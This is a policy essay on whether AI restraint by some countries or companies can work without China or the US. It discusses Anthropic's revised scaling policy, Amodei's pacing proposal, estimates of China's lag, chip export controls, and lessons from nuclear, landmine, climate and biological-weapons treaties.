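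Unequal terms could still work if they compensated the state that gave up more. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, although when technological leadership is very valuable, this depends on how far ahead the leader is. An American offer of this kind to China would conflict directly with current controls on chips.

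### Does fear of a rival really change behaviour?

The clearest evidence comes from past technology races. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he and others on the bomb project remained worried until after the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb helped keep the project going anyway. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

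A mistaken belief about a rival can have the same effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. These cases were chosen to fit the theory, so they illustrate it but don't test it. They are still a warning for AI, because outsiders have only rough estimates of China's computing power.

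The best example in AI is a company's promise. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development of more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argues in the new version that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

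This is close to what the race models predict. When the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know each other's skill, the leader's safety level rises with the size of its lead, so a company with a large lead can take precautions that a company in a close race cannot. If Anthropic had only wanted an excuse not to pause, it could have dropped the pause altogether instead of tying it to its lead.

But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the original promise. By 2026, keeping the promise could also hurt its business more, because its models were much more capable and a pause had become a realistic possibility. A company with investors and paying customers would have reasons to avoid a pause even without competitors. The new condition is also convenient for Anthropic, which itself judges whether its lead is significant and may never have to pause in a close race.

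The change is good evidence that Anthropic's promise became less attractive when keeping it might be expensive, but weaker evidence that rivalry was the cause. A better test of rivalry's role would be whether Anthropic accepts a mandatory pause that also binds its competitors, or delays a model on its own when it clearly leads. Its signature on the Paris Call is weak evidence either way, because the call sets no shared limits on risk.

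Even if rivalry was the main cause, several of Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and the US government could bind all of them with one law without waiting for China to sign anything. The companies would then probably make the same argument about their Chinese competitors, but those competitors have far less computing power.

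## How much time can restraint by some countries buy?

Opponents of an AI slowdown often argue that if the leading country holds back, its rival will take the lead. Trump says the United States must stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). In September 2026 he called demands for his government to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

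Restraint by American developers would buy little time if China were close behind and kept advancing at the same pace whatever they did. Researchers can roughly estimate how far behind China is, but they know much less about how its pace would change if American developers slowed down.

### Amodei's proposal

The plan that Leavy and Trump were attacking came from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he does not want them to stop training. His plan has three steps:

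1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

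Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

He answers the objection about China by proposing to slow China down as well. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but also that global pacing would require China's cooperation. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He urged governments to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorised copying of American models, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

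Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in it, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he also argued that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

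Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes Amodei calling this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". He said American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months.

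The delay may not have slowed frontier AI development in the United States at all, because Google launched four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. One company's restraint can gain little time when its competitors are so close. Researchers at Fudan University note that Anthropic itself has said a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than one across several countries.

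### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. In May 2026 it found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

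How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on cyber capabilities as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a similar lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models on cyber tasks. For reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch estimated a lag of about seven months.

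None of these estimates measures the overall gap between the United States and China. Epoch's index figure compares open models with closed ones, and both countries have some of each. The cyber estimates cover one skill, and the British one covers only two models.

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article suggests adding two months, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer. Public tests may also make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are, since *How far behind are open models* found that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Seven to nine months is therefore a better estimate of the American lead than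 four months, though still a rough one.

### What a lead can buy

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and stops completely for a year. If its rival continues at its usual pace, the rival catches up after four months and ends the year eight months ahead. At half that pace, the rival catches up after eight months and ends the year two months ahead. If the lead were seven months, the rival would end the year five months ahead at full pace but one month behind at half pace.

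A slowdown uses up a lead more gradually than a halt. If the leader works at half pace and the rival at full pace, the rival gains half a month every month. A four-month lead then lasts eight months, and a seven-month lead lasts fourteen.

The date that matters most for safety is when anyone first builds a system with some dangerous capability. If the leader waits too long, the rival will build it first. Suppose the leader needs another 12 months of normal work to build such a system. The table shows the longest delay the leader can add before the rival builds one.

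| Leader's current lead | Rival at full pace | Rival at three-quarters pace | Rival at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 9 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| 13 months | 13 months | 21 months | 38 months |

If the rival keeps its usual pace, the delay cannot be longer than the lead. A delay of seven to nine months would be useful, but it is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. His plan therefore requires China to slow down or agree to a limit, unless the American lead is larger than it appears.

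The waiting period in his second essay would use up a lead slowly. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next generation, except for safety work. If each generation normally takes six months and the wait adds two, the leader's pace falls by a quarter, and a four-month lead over a rival at full pace lasts 16 months. If the wait adds three months, the lead lasts 12. The lead would probably last longer than this, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

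### Chips

China's shortage of chips is probably the strongest limit on how fast it can develop AI. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the US Senate that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power. In his view, China lags meaningfully only in computing power, because it cannot make enough AI chips at home.

American export controls are meant to prolong that shortage. They cover the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them, although Trump has been willing to sell China some chips, such as Nvidia's H200. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided these chips to develop its own industry. China is therefore accepting some delay now in the hope of depending less on American suppliers later.

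The rule of 16 November 2026 extends the controls to chips that never enter China. A foreign data centre can rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips before its suppliers need a licence, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reported. Linked data centres count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites. The rule can also apply to chips already in a data centre if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers.

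The rule lets officials grant licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and gives operators that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get one. That period runs until February 2027, so it is too early to say how much the rule will slow Chinese developers. It could matter a good deal if officials enforce it, since rented chips may be a third of what those developers can use for their most advanced training.

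Losing a third of its computing power would slow China by less than a third, because each step up in capability takes several times the computing power of the last. For the same reason, a large advantage in chips produces a fairly modest lead. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months to the lead. By this arithmetic, American developers could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead.

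These conversions are rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold advantage as worth one to two years. It also says that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. If so, export controls could have an effect for a long time, but not indefinitely.

### Copying and theft

Chinese developers make up part of the difference by learning from American models. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13-month lead, which fits the observed gap of about seven months. In September, three American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the method.

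American companies are trying to stop others from copying their models by training on the outputs. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and that Anthropic thinks, based on early evidence, that this and other measures had reduced the data available to copiers by 90–99%. Anthropic still expects copiers to find ways around the measures. Customers who use a model to write software can also see the code and many of the steps the model took, and can train another model on them.

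Stealing a model's trained parameters, or weights, would be faster still. A thief would immediately have the leader's model, including any capabilities the leader had not released, but would still need chips to run it and to train a successor. Anthropic said one reason for its delay was to protect its weights better. It has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

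Such a delay can protect a lead as well as use it up. Suppose a seven-month lead depends entirely on one model, and theft would wipe it out. A six-week delay uses up about a month and a half of that lead. On average, the delay saves more of the lead than it uses if the extra security lowers the chance of theft by more than about 21 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks of work, but any improvement in alignment would be an additional benefit.

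### Does the follower slow when the leader slows?

ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, at least partly. The article compares them to a cyclist riding close behind another to save energy. Besides distilling American models, they can wait for training data to become cheaper and use methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might stay about the same. Limits on American computing power or research would reduce the lead, but the author doubts that they would eliminate it.

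Copying lets a follower stay close but does not make it permanently faster. By the estimates above, Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind without copying instead of seven, so losing it would set them back about six months once, not six months every year.

That could still change the result of a year-long American pause. At the end of it, the Americans would be 12 months behind where they would otherwise have been, and Chinese developers relying on their own work would be about 13 months behind that same point. The two would be roughly level, whereas the simple calculation puts the Chinese five months ahead. However, Chinese developers could keep copying the models already on the market until they caught up, so the effect would come late in the pause.

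A delay of a few months would not necessarily hand China the lead, but a halt of a year or longer is much more likely to. This conclusion rests on estimates, because no government has yet deliberately slowed all its frontier developers. China might also respond to a slowdown by spending more, as some race models predict for a rival that sees a chance to win.

### Do export controls make an agreement more likely?

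Anthropic has described two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and defended its lead in computing power. In the other, Chinese companies have used gaps in the controls to catch up. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are more likely to succeed in the first. One reason could be that a government with little hope of winning a race has more to gain from limiting it.

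The opposite view is that controls make the excluded power less willing to agree. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and lead to an arms race. China's official reaction gives this view some support. Global Times called Amodei's first essay a "Cold War playbook", KPBS reports, and the foreign ministry said fearmongering would disrupt global AI governance.

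The answer also depends on how long the competition lasts. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide it, and points out that Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. If the decisive period comes later, China will have more time to build its own chip industry and may have less reason to cooperate.

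Events so far do not show whether pressure makes China more willing to accept a limit. The two governments have started an AI dialogue despite the controls, but it has not limited either country's developers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

China can retaliate too. Kyle Chan told NDTV that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can restrict rare earth exports and American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

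Even if controls buy time, they make American models safer only if developers use that time for safety work. The Trump administration has tightened the controls while refusing to slow American companies, so a larger lead may only let the United States reach dangerous capabilities further ahead of China.

### Precautions that cost little time

Many safety requirements would barely reduce a lead. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the testing required by American proposals at the time would add about 0.1% to the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI laboratories said that staff, complexity and delay might raise this to 1%. Outside audits and checks on the location of chips might add another 1%. If a 1% cost meant a 1% delay, a year's work would be delayed by less than four days.

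These estimates are informal, and the rules Amodei now proposes are stricter. Still, much of what he asks for, including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, could happen while development continues. China's absence is therefore a weak reason to reject these requirements, even for someone who thinks losing the lead would be a disaster.

Amodei would also let regulators block the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no specific thresholds. The length of the delay would depend on how often developers' safeguards were inadequate and how long they took to fix them. A careful developer might be delayed a few days, while one that could not make its model safe might have to stop for months.

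Holding models back from the public may protect the American lead by giving Chinese developers less to copy, and it gives testers more time before criminals can use a model. But it does not prevent accidents during training and testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, so developers also have to take more care at those stages.

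## What happened to earlier treaties that major powers stayed out of?

Governments have often made treaties on weapons and pollution without the United States, Russia or China. Some of these worked surprisingly well, while at least one seems to have moved the problem to other countries. The treaty on biological weapons included both the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale.

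### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Of the two absent powers, France promised in 1968 to act as if it were a member, while China denounced the treaty. American officials believe that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s. The three states that never joined all built nuclear weapons, although Israel has never admitted it.

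Members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty have a much better record. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Iraq and Libya tried while they were members, and North Korea tested its first bomb three years after announcing its withdrawal. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

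Kennedy's fear is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty. Many of the countries he worried about had little interest in a bomb or relied on American protection. The United States also pressed Taiwan and South Korea hard to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. The treaty's defenders reply that inspections reassure each member about its neighbours and make cheating riskier.

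Researchers have tried to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 statistical studies, with mixed results. The main objection to the studies that favour the treaty is that states are more likely to join if they don't want the bomb. Suppose that 10 of 100 states want a bomb and that the treaty has no effect. The other 90 states join, as do six of the ten. Half of those six build a bomb, and so do half of the four that stay out. Three of the 96 members would then have a bomb, compared with two of the four outsiders. From a simple comparison of the two groups, it would seem that the treaty had cut the rate from 50% to 3%.

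The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by accounting for how inclined each state was to make such commitments. They still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. But no correction can fully solve the problem, because nearly every state has joined and the few that haven't are unusual.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept some states from seeking nuclear weapons, though nobody can say how many. The absence of France and China did limited damage because the treaty's main aim was to stop new states from getting the bomb, and these two already had it. China did more harm by helping Pakistan develop nuclear weapons than by keeping its own.

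### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. Its minimum participation clause requires 44 named states to ratify it first, and nine have not. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel signed but did not ratify, while India, Pakistan and North Korea did neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

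Nuclear testing nearly stopped after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, even though some major powers have not ratified it. States had carried out more than 2,000 tests in the 51 years before then, or about 40 a year. They have carried out fewer than a dozen in the 30 years since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

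The treaty was not the only reason testing stopped. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, as Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* notes, and the United States stopped in 1992. When negotiations began in 1994, the Cold War was over and both countries had data from hundreds of explosions. The treaty probably had its clearest effect on France and China, which were still testing. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, reports that both announced during the talks that they needed a few more tests. Both finished in 1996, so the approaching ban may have hurried some tests as well as preventing later ones.

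Powers outside the treaty have had their own reasons not to test. The United States has carried out more than half of all nuclear tests. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports experts' view that if it resumed testing, other nations would too, and would get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Russia says it will test only if another power does so first. This is closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma, because each major power seems to prefer that nobody tests.

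Such restraint depends on countries being able to see what the others do. The treaty organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network, and its head, Robert Floyd, says the network can detect even a relatively small weapons explosion anywhere. Very small ones are harder to detect. In 2026 the United States accused China of having conducted a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the available seismic data are inconclusive. Short-notice inspections could help settle such disputes, but inspectors have no right to make them until the treaty enters into force, which the participation clause has so far prevented.

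The moratorium on nuclear testing looked less secure in 2026 than it had for many years. Trump had said in late 2025 that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which both deny testing. By October, the United States was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. The United States also set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect nuclear tests muffled by an underground cavity (Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

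On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that month that the global testing moratorium still existed, but that a test by one major power could set off a "domino effect".

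### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, and requires them to clear mined land. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 members, and 15 states outside the treaty that produce the mines or keep the option to do so.

Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines. More than 50 countries had made these mines at some point before the treaty, but production has since become much less common, and the open trade in them has almost disappeared. Some of this would have happened without the treaty. The United States, for example, stopped exporting the mines in 1992.

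The stigma also seems to have influenced countries outside the treaty. For three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used almost no antipersonnel mines, although no treaty barred them from doing so. They had other weapons and fought few wars in which mines would have helped much, so the stigma was probably only part of the reason. The stigma did not stop Russia from laying huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

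Recorded landmine casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but then rose again. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria. Neither country is a member of the treaty, and together they had about half the total. Among members, Afghanistan had the most casualties, at almost 500.

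These figures are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. They include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not ban, and they rise and fall with wars. Improvised mines hurt 1,530 people in 2025, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, make many of these mines. Clearance and the destruction of stockpiles have almost certainly saved lives, but nobody knows how many of the stockpiled mines armies would have used.

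The treaty eventually lost some of its members because Russia stayed out. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, all citing the security situation in their region. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028. Each had destroyed about a million mines as a member. Ukraine has not withdrawn, but it makes and uses the banned mines. It has also tried to suspend the treaty during the war, which the Landmine Monitor calls unlawful.

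The five countries that left are all close to Russia. Most members are not, and nearly all of them have stayed. Lebanon even joined during a conflict. A country's refusal to join therefore seems to weaken a treaty most among the members that expect to fight that country.

### The Kyoto Protocol and measured leakage

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. China ratified it but did not have to accept a limit, so the treaty did not restrict emissions from either of the world's two largest emitters.

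Leakage is usually hard to observe, but economists could measure it here because statistics record where goods are made and who buys them. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) compared the carbon dioxide that a country emits on its own territory with its carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. If a country closes a steelworks and imports the same steel, its domestic emissions fall but its footprint does not.

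A 2011 manuscript on the Kyoto Protocol covers 40 countries that produce more than 80% of world emissions. It compares each country's average for 1997–2000 with its average for 2004–2007, leaving out the years around 2002, when most of the committed countries ratified. Emissions per person grew by 4% in the countries with Kyoto limits and by 20% in the others. The difference in the growth of carbon footprints was only about half as large.

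That comparison could mislead for the same reason as the nuclear one, since countries that expected their emissions to fall anyway would have been more willing to accept a limit. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore looked for factors that predict whether a country joined Kyoto but don't themselves affect emissions. They mainly used membership in the International Criminal Court, on the theory that governments that like multilateral institutions tend to join both. They also used the membership of nearby countries and past population growth.

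| Outcome | Estimated effect of accepting a Kyoto limit |
|---|---|
| Emissions on the country's own territory | About 7% lower |
| Carbon footprint | No measurable change |
| Net carbon imports as a share of domestic emissions | About 14 percentage points higher |

One paper concludes that the Kyoto Protocol had "at best no effect" on worldwide emissions. Members emitted less at home than they otherwise would have, but their consumers bought more goods whose production had caused emissions elsewhere. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) looked at trade between pairs of countries and found that emissions limits raised a country's carbon imports from countries without limits by about 8%.

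This leakage was much worse than most forecasts. The manuscript cites one earlier model that predicted leakage of 15% to 25%, depending on the carbon tax, and another that predicted more than 100% in one scenario.

The estimates are uncertain because China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports then boomed. The analysis makes some allowance for China, and countries without limits also bought more Chinese goods, but the effects of the two events are hard to separate completely. The data also stop in 2007, before the limits applied.

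A separate study led by Glen Peters found that counting outsourced production shrank Europe's 6% cut in emissions to 1%, according to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*. The study shows that production moved, which is consistent with Kyoto driving it abroad, but it doesn't show that Kyoto was the cause.

Leakage also depends on a treaty's trade rules. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals restricted imports from countries that had not joined, but Kyoto did not.

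### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom were members when it took effect in 1975. France and China joined in 1984.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation, did much of the work, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after defectors had described it.

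The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments later negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

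The Biological Weapons Convention probably changed the superpowers' behaviour very little. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and the Soviet Union kept working on its own. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected, said he had believed the Americans were still running a programme. Reliable inspections on both sides might have corrected that mistake.

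The treaty may have done more to discourage other states, since few of them seem to have built such weapons. But for nearly 20 years outsiders had little idea how large the Soviet programme was, so the lack of known violations today is not strong evidence of compliance.

### How well do treaties work in general?

Individual cases are easy to choose selectively. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to include every statistical evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies, 82 of which had enough detail to combine. One of the researchers told Nautilus that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

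Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The researchers found no measurable benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters or security. Some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they break them.

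Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from the treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Treaties negotiated by more countries had weaker results, perhaps because each extra country can demand softer terms.

Studies that measured from the date of signature found larger treaty effects than those that measured from ratification, which is more encouraging for texts that never become binding. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that there was no effect at entry into force. This fits the history of the test ban, which changed behaviour without becoming law. The researchers think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duties that follow. Another possible reason is that governments make the easy changes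 early.

These averages are a warning, but they don't show whether any particular treaty worked. The analysis covers only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, all of them ones that researchers could study statistically. Hoffman and colleagues combined these different studies by converting every result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of error. A high score can mean a large effect, or a small one that researchers measured precisely, so the scores are a poor measure of how much good a treaty did. The analysis could also easily miss the benefit of a treaty that prevents rare disasters.

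The result on enforcement does not prove causation either, because governments choose which treaties to enforce and may choose those they already want to work. But it is consistent with Downs and his colleagues' argument that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Almost none of the current international texts on AI provide for any enforcement.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The table compares the activities that these treaties tried to limit with two kinds of AI activity. The ratings are rough judgments.

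| Activity | Can other countries see it? | Few suppliers? | Military value | Commercial value | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building nuclear weapons | Partly | Yes | Very high | Low | Slow |
| Testing nuclear weapons | Yes, unless very small | Not relevant | Moderate for states that have already tested | None | Slow |
| Making and laying landmines | Laying, usually | No | Moderate | Low | Slow |
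| Emitting carbon dioxide | Yes | No | Low | Very high | Slow |
| Making biological weapons | Hardly | No | Disputed | None, but ordinary biology has a great deal | Moderate |
| Training a frontier model | The data centre, but not what happens inside | Yes | High | Very high | Very fast |
| Running an open-weight model | Hardly | No | Moderate | High | Fast |

The common comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is partly right for training large models. A nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and after India's first test in 1974 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed on export rules. Frontier developers similarly need large numbers of advanced chips, which come from very few companies. The comparison fails once a developer has released a model's weights or a thief has stolen them, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing, while every new bomb needs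 more nuclear material.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly had to restrain countries without the bomb, whereas a treaty to slow frontier AI would have to restrain the countries leading its development. Without the United States or China, such a treaty would be more like a disarmament treaty without the countries that have the weapons.

The nuclear test ban is the most hopeful precedent, because major powers have kept to it for decades without ratifying it. Its success depended on two conditions that AI does not currently meet. First, other countries can detect an underground explosion from its seismic waves, whereas a dangerous training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside the building. Second, the states with the largest arsenals had learned most of what they needed from testing before they stopped, but AI developers still expect to gain a great deal from their next model.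 A similar informal limit on AI might become possible if returns from larger models fell sharply, or if governments could reliably monitor what data centres were doing.

The biological weapons case is the closer match for work done inside laboratories. The Soviet Union hid weapons work among civilian research that used the same equipment, and a government could similarly hide a forbidden AI project in a commercial data centre. Bringing in every major power would therefore not be enough without good verification. Verification should be easier for AI in one respect, because frontier training needs far more equipment and electricity than a biological laboratory does.

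The landmine treaty is a useful guide for military AI, including the autonomous weapons that governments are discussing. A coalition without the great powers can make a weapon less respectable and much less common. But members with the most dangerous neighbours may leave when they feel threatened, so a treaty that looks strong in peacetime could lose the armies most likely to use the weapon in a war.

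Nuclear weapons, landmines and biological weapons have little or no civilian market, so governments could ban them without much harm to their companies. Limiting carbon dioxide emissions does hurt companies, which makes Kyoto the best warning about commercial pressure. An AI company that faces strict rules at home can rent chips abroad much faster than a steel company can move its factories. But it can move only as much work as the chips available abroad can handle, and at present that supply is quite limited.

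Kyoto's numbers should not be used to forecast the effects of an AI agreement, because the danger of AI work depends partly on who does it, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Moving all of a member's emissions abroad does not change the harm to the climate. When risky AI work moves to a less careful developer outside the agreement, the danger can grow even if less work takes place in total, or shrink if that developer has too few chips to continue the work.

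These analogies are all weakest on speed. France and China took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still needs nine ratifications to enter into force after 30 years. The treaties could remain relevant despite these delays because a nuclear explosion in 1996 was much the same kind of event as one in 1968. But Chinese AI models trail American ones by less than a year on most estimates, so a country that stayed out could catch up with today's most advanced models before a traditional treaty had opened for signature.

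## Do commitments hold companies whose governments stay out?

Companies can still follow an AI safety commitment when their government stays out of it. They can make the promise themselves, as sixteen did at Seoul in 2024, though such a pledge is only as strong as their goodwill and fear of embarrassment. If they sell in a foreign market where the law requires the same thing, they have to comply there even if their own government disagrees. How well that law works depends on how much they want to keep their customers in that market.

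### The Seoul pledges

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments gave each company one task with a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, each company had to state in its framework the level at which a risk would be intolerable, how it would keep its models below that level, and what it would do if it could not, up to abandoning the model.

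The text lets each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". A company can withhold some details from the public to protect commercial secrets. It can also change its approach later if it publicly explains why, so a company that weakens its framework and gives its reasons has arguably kept its word.

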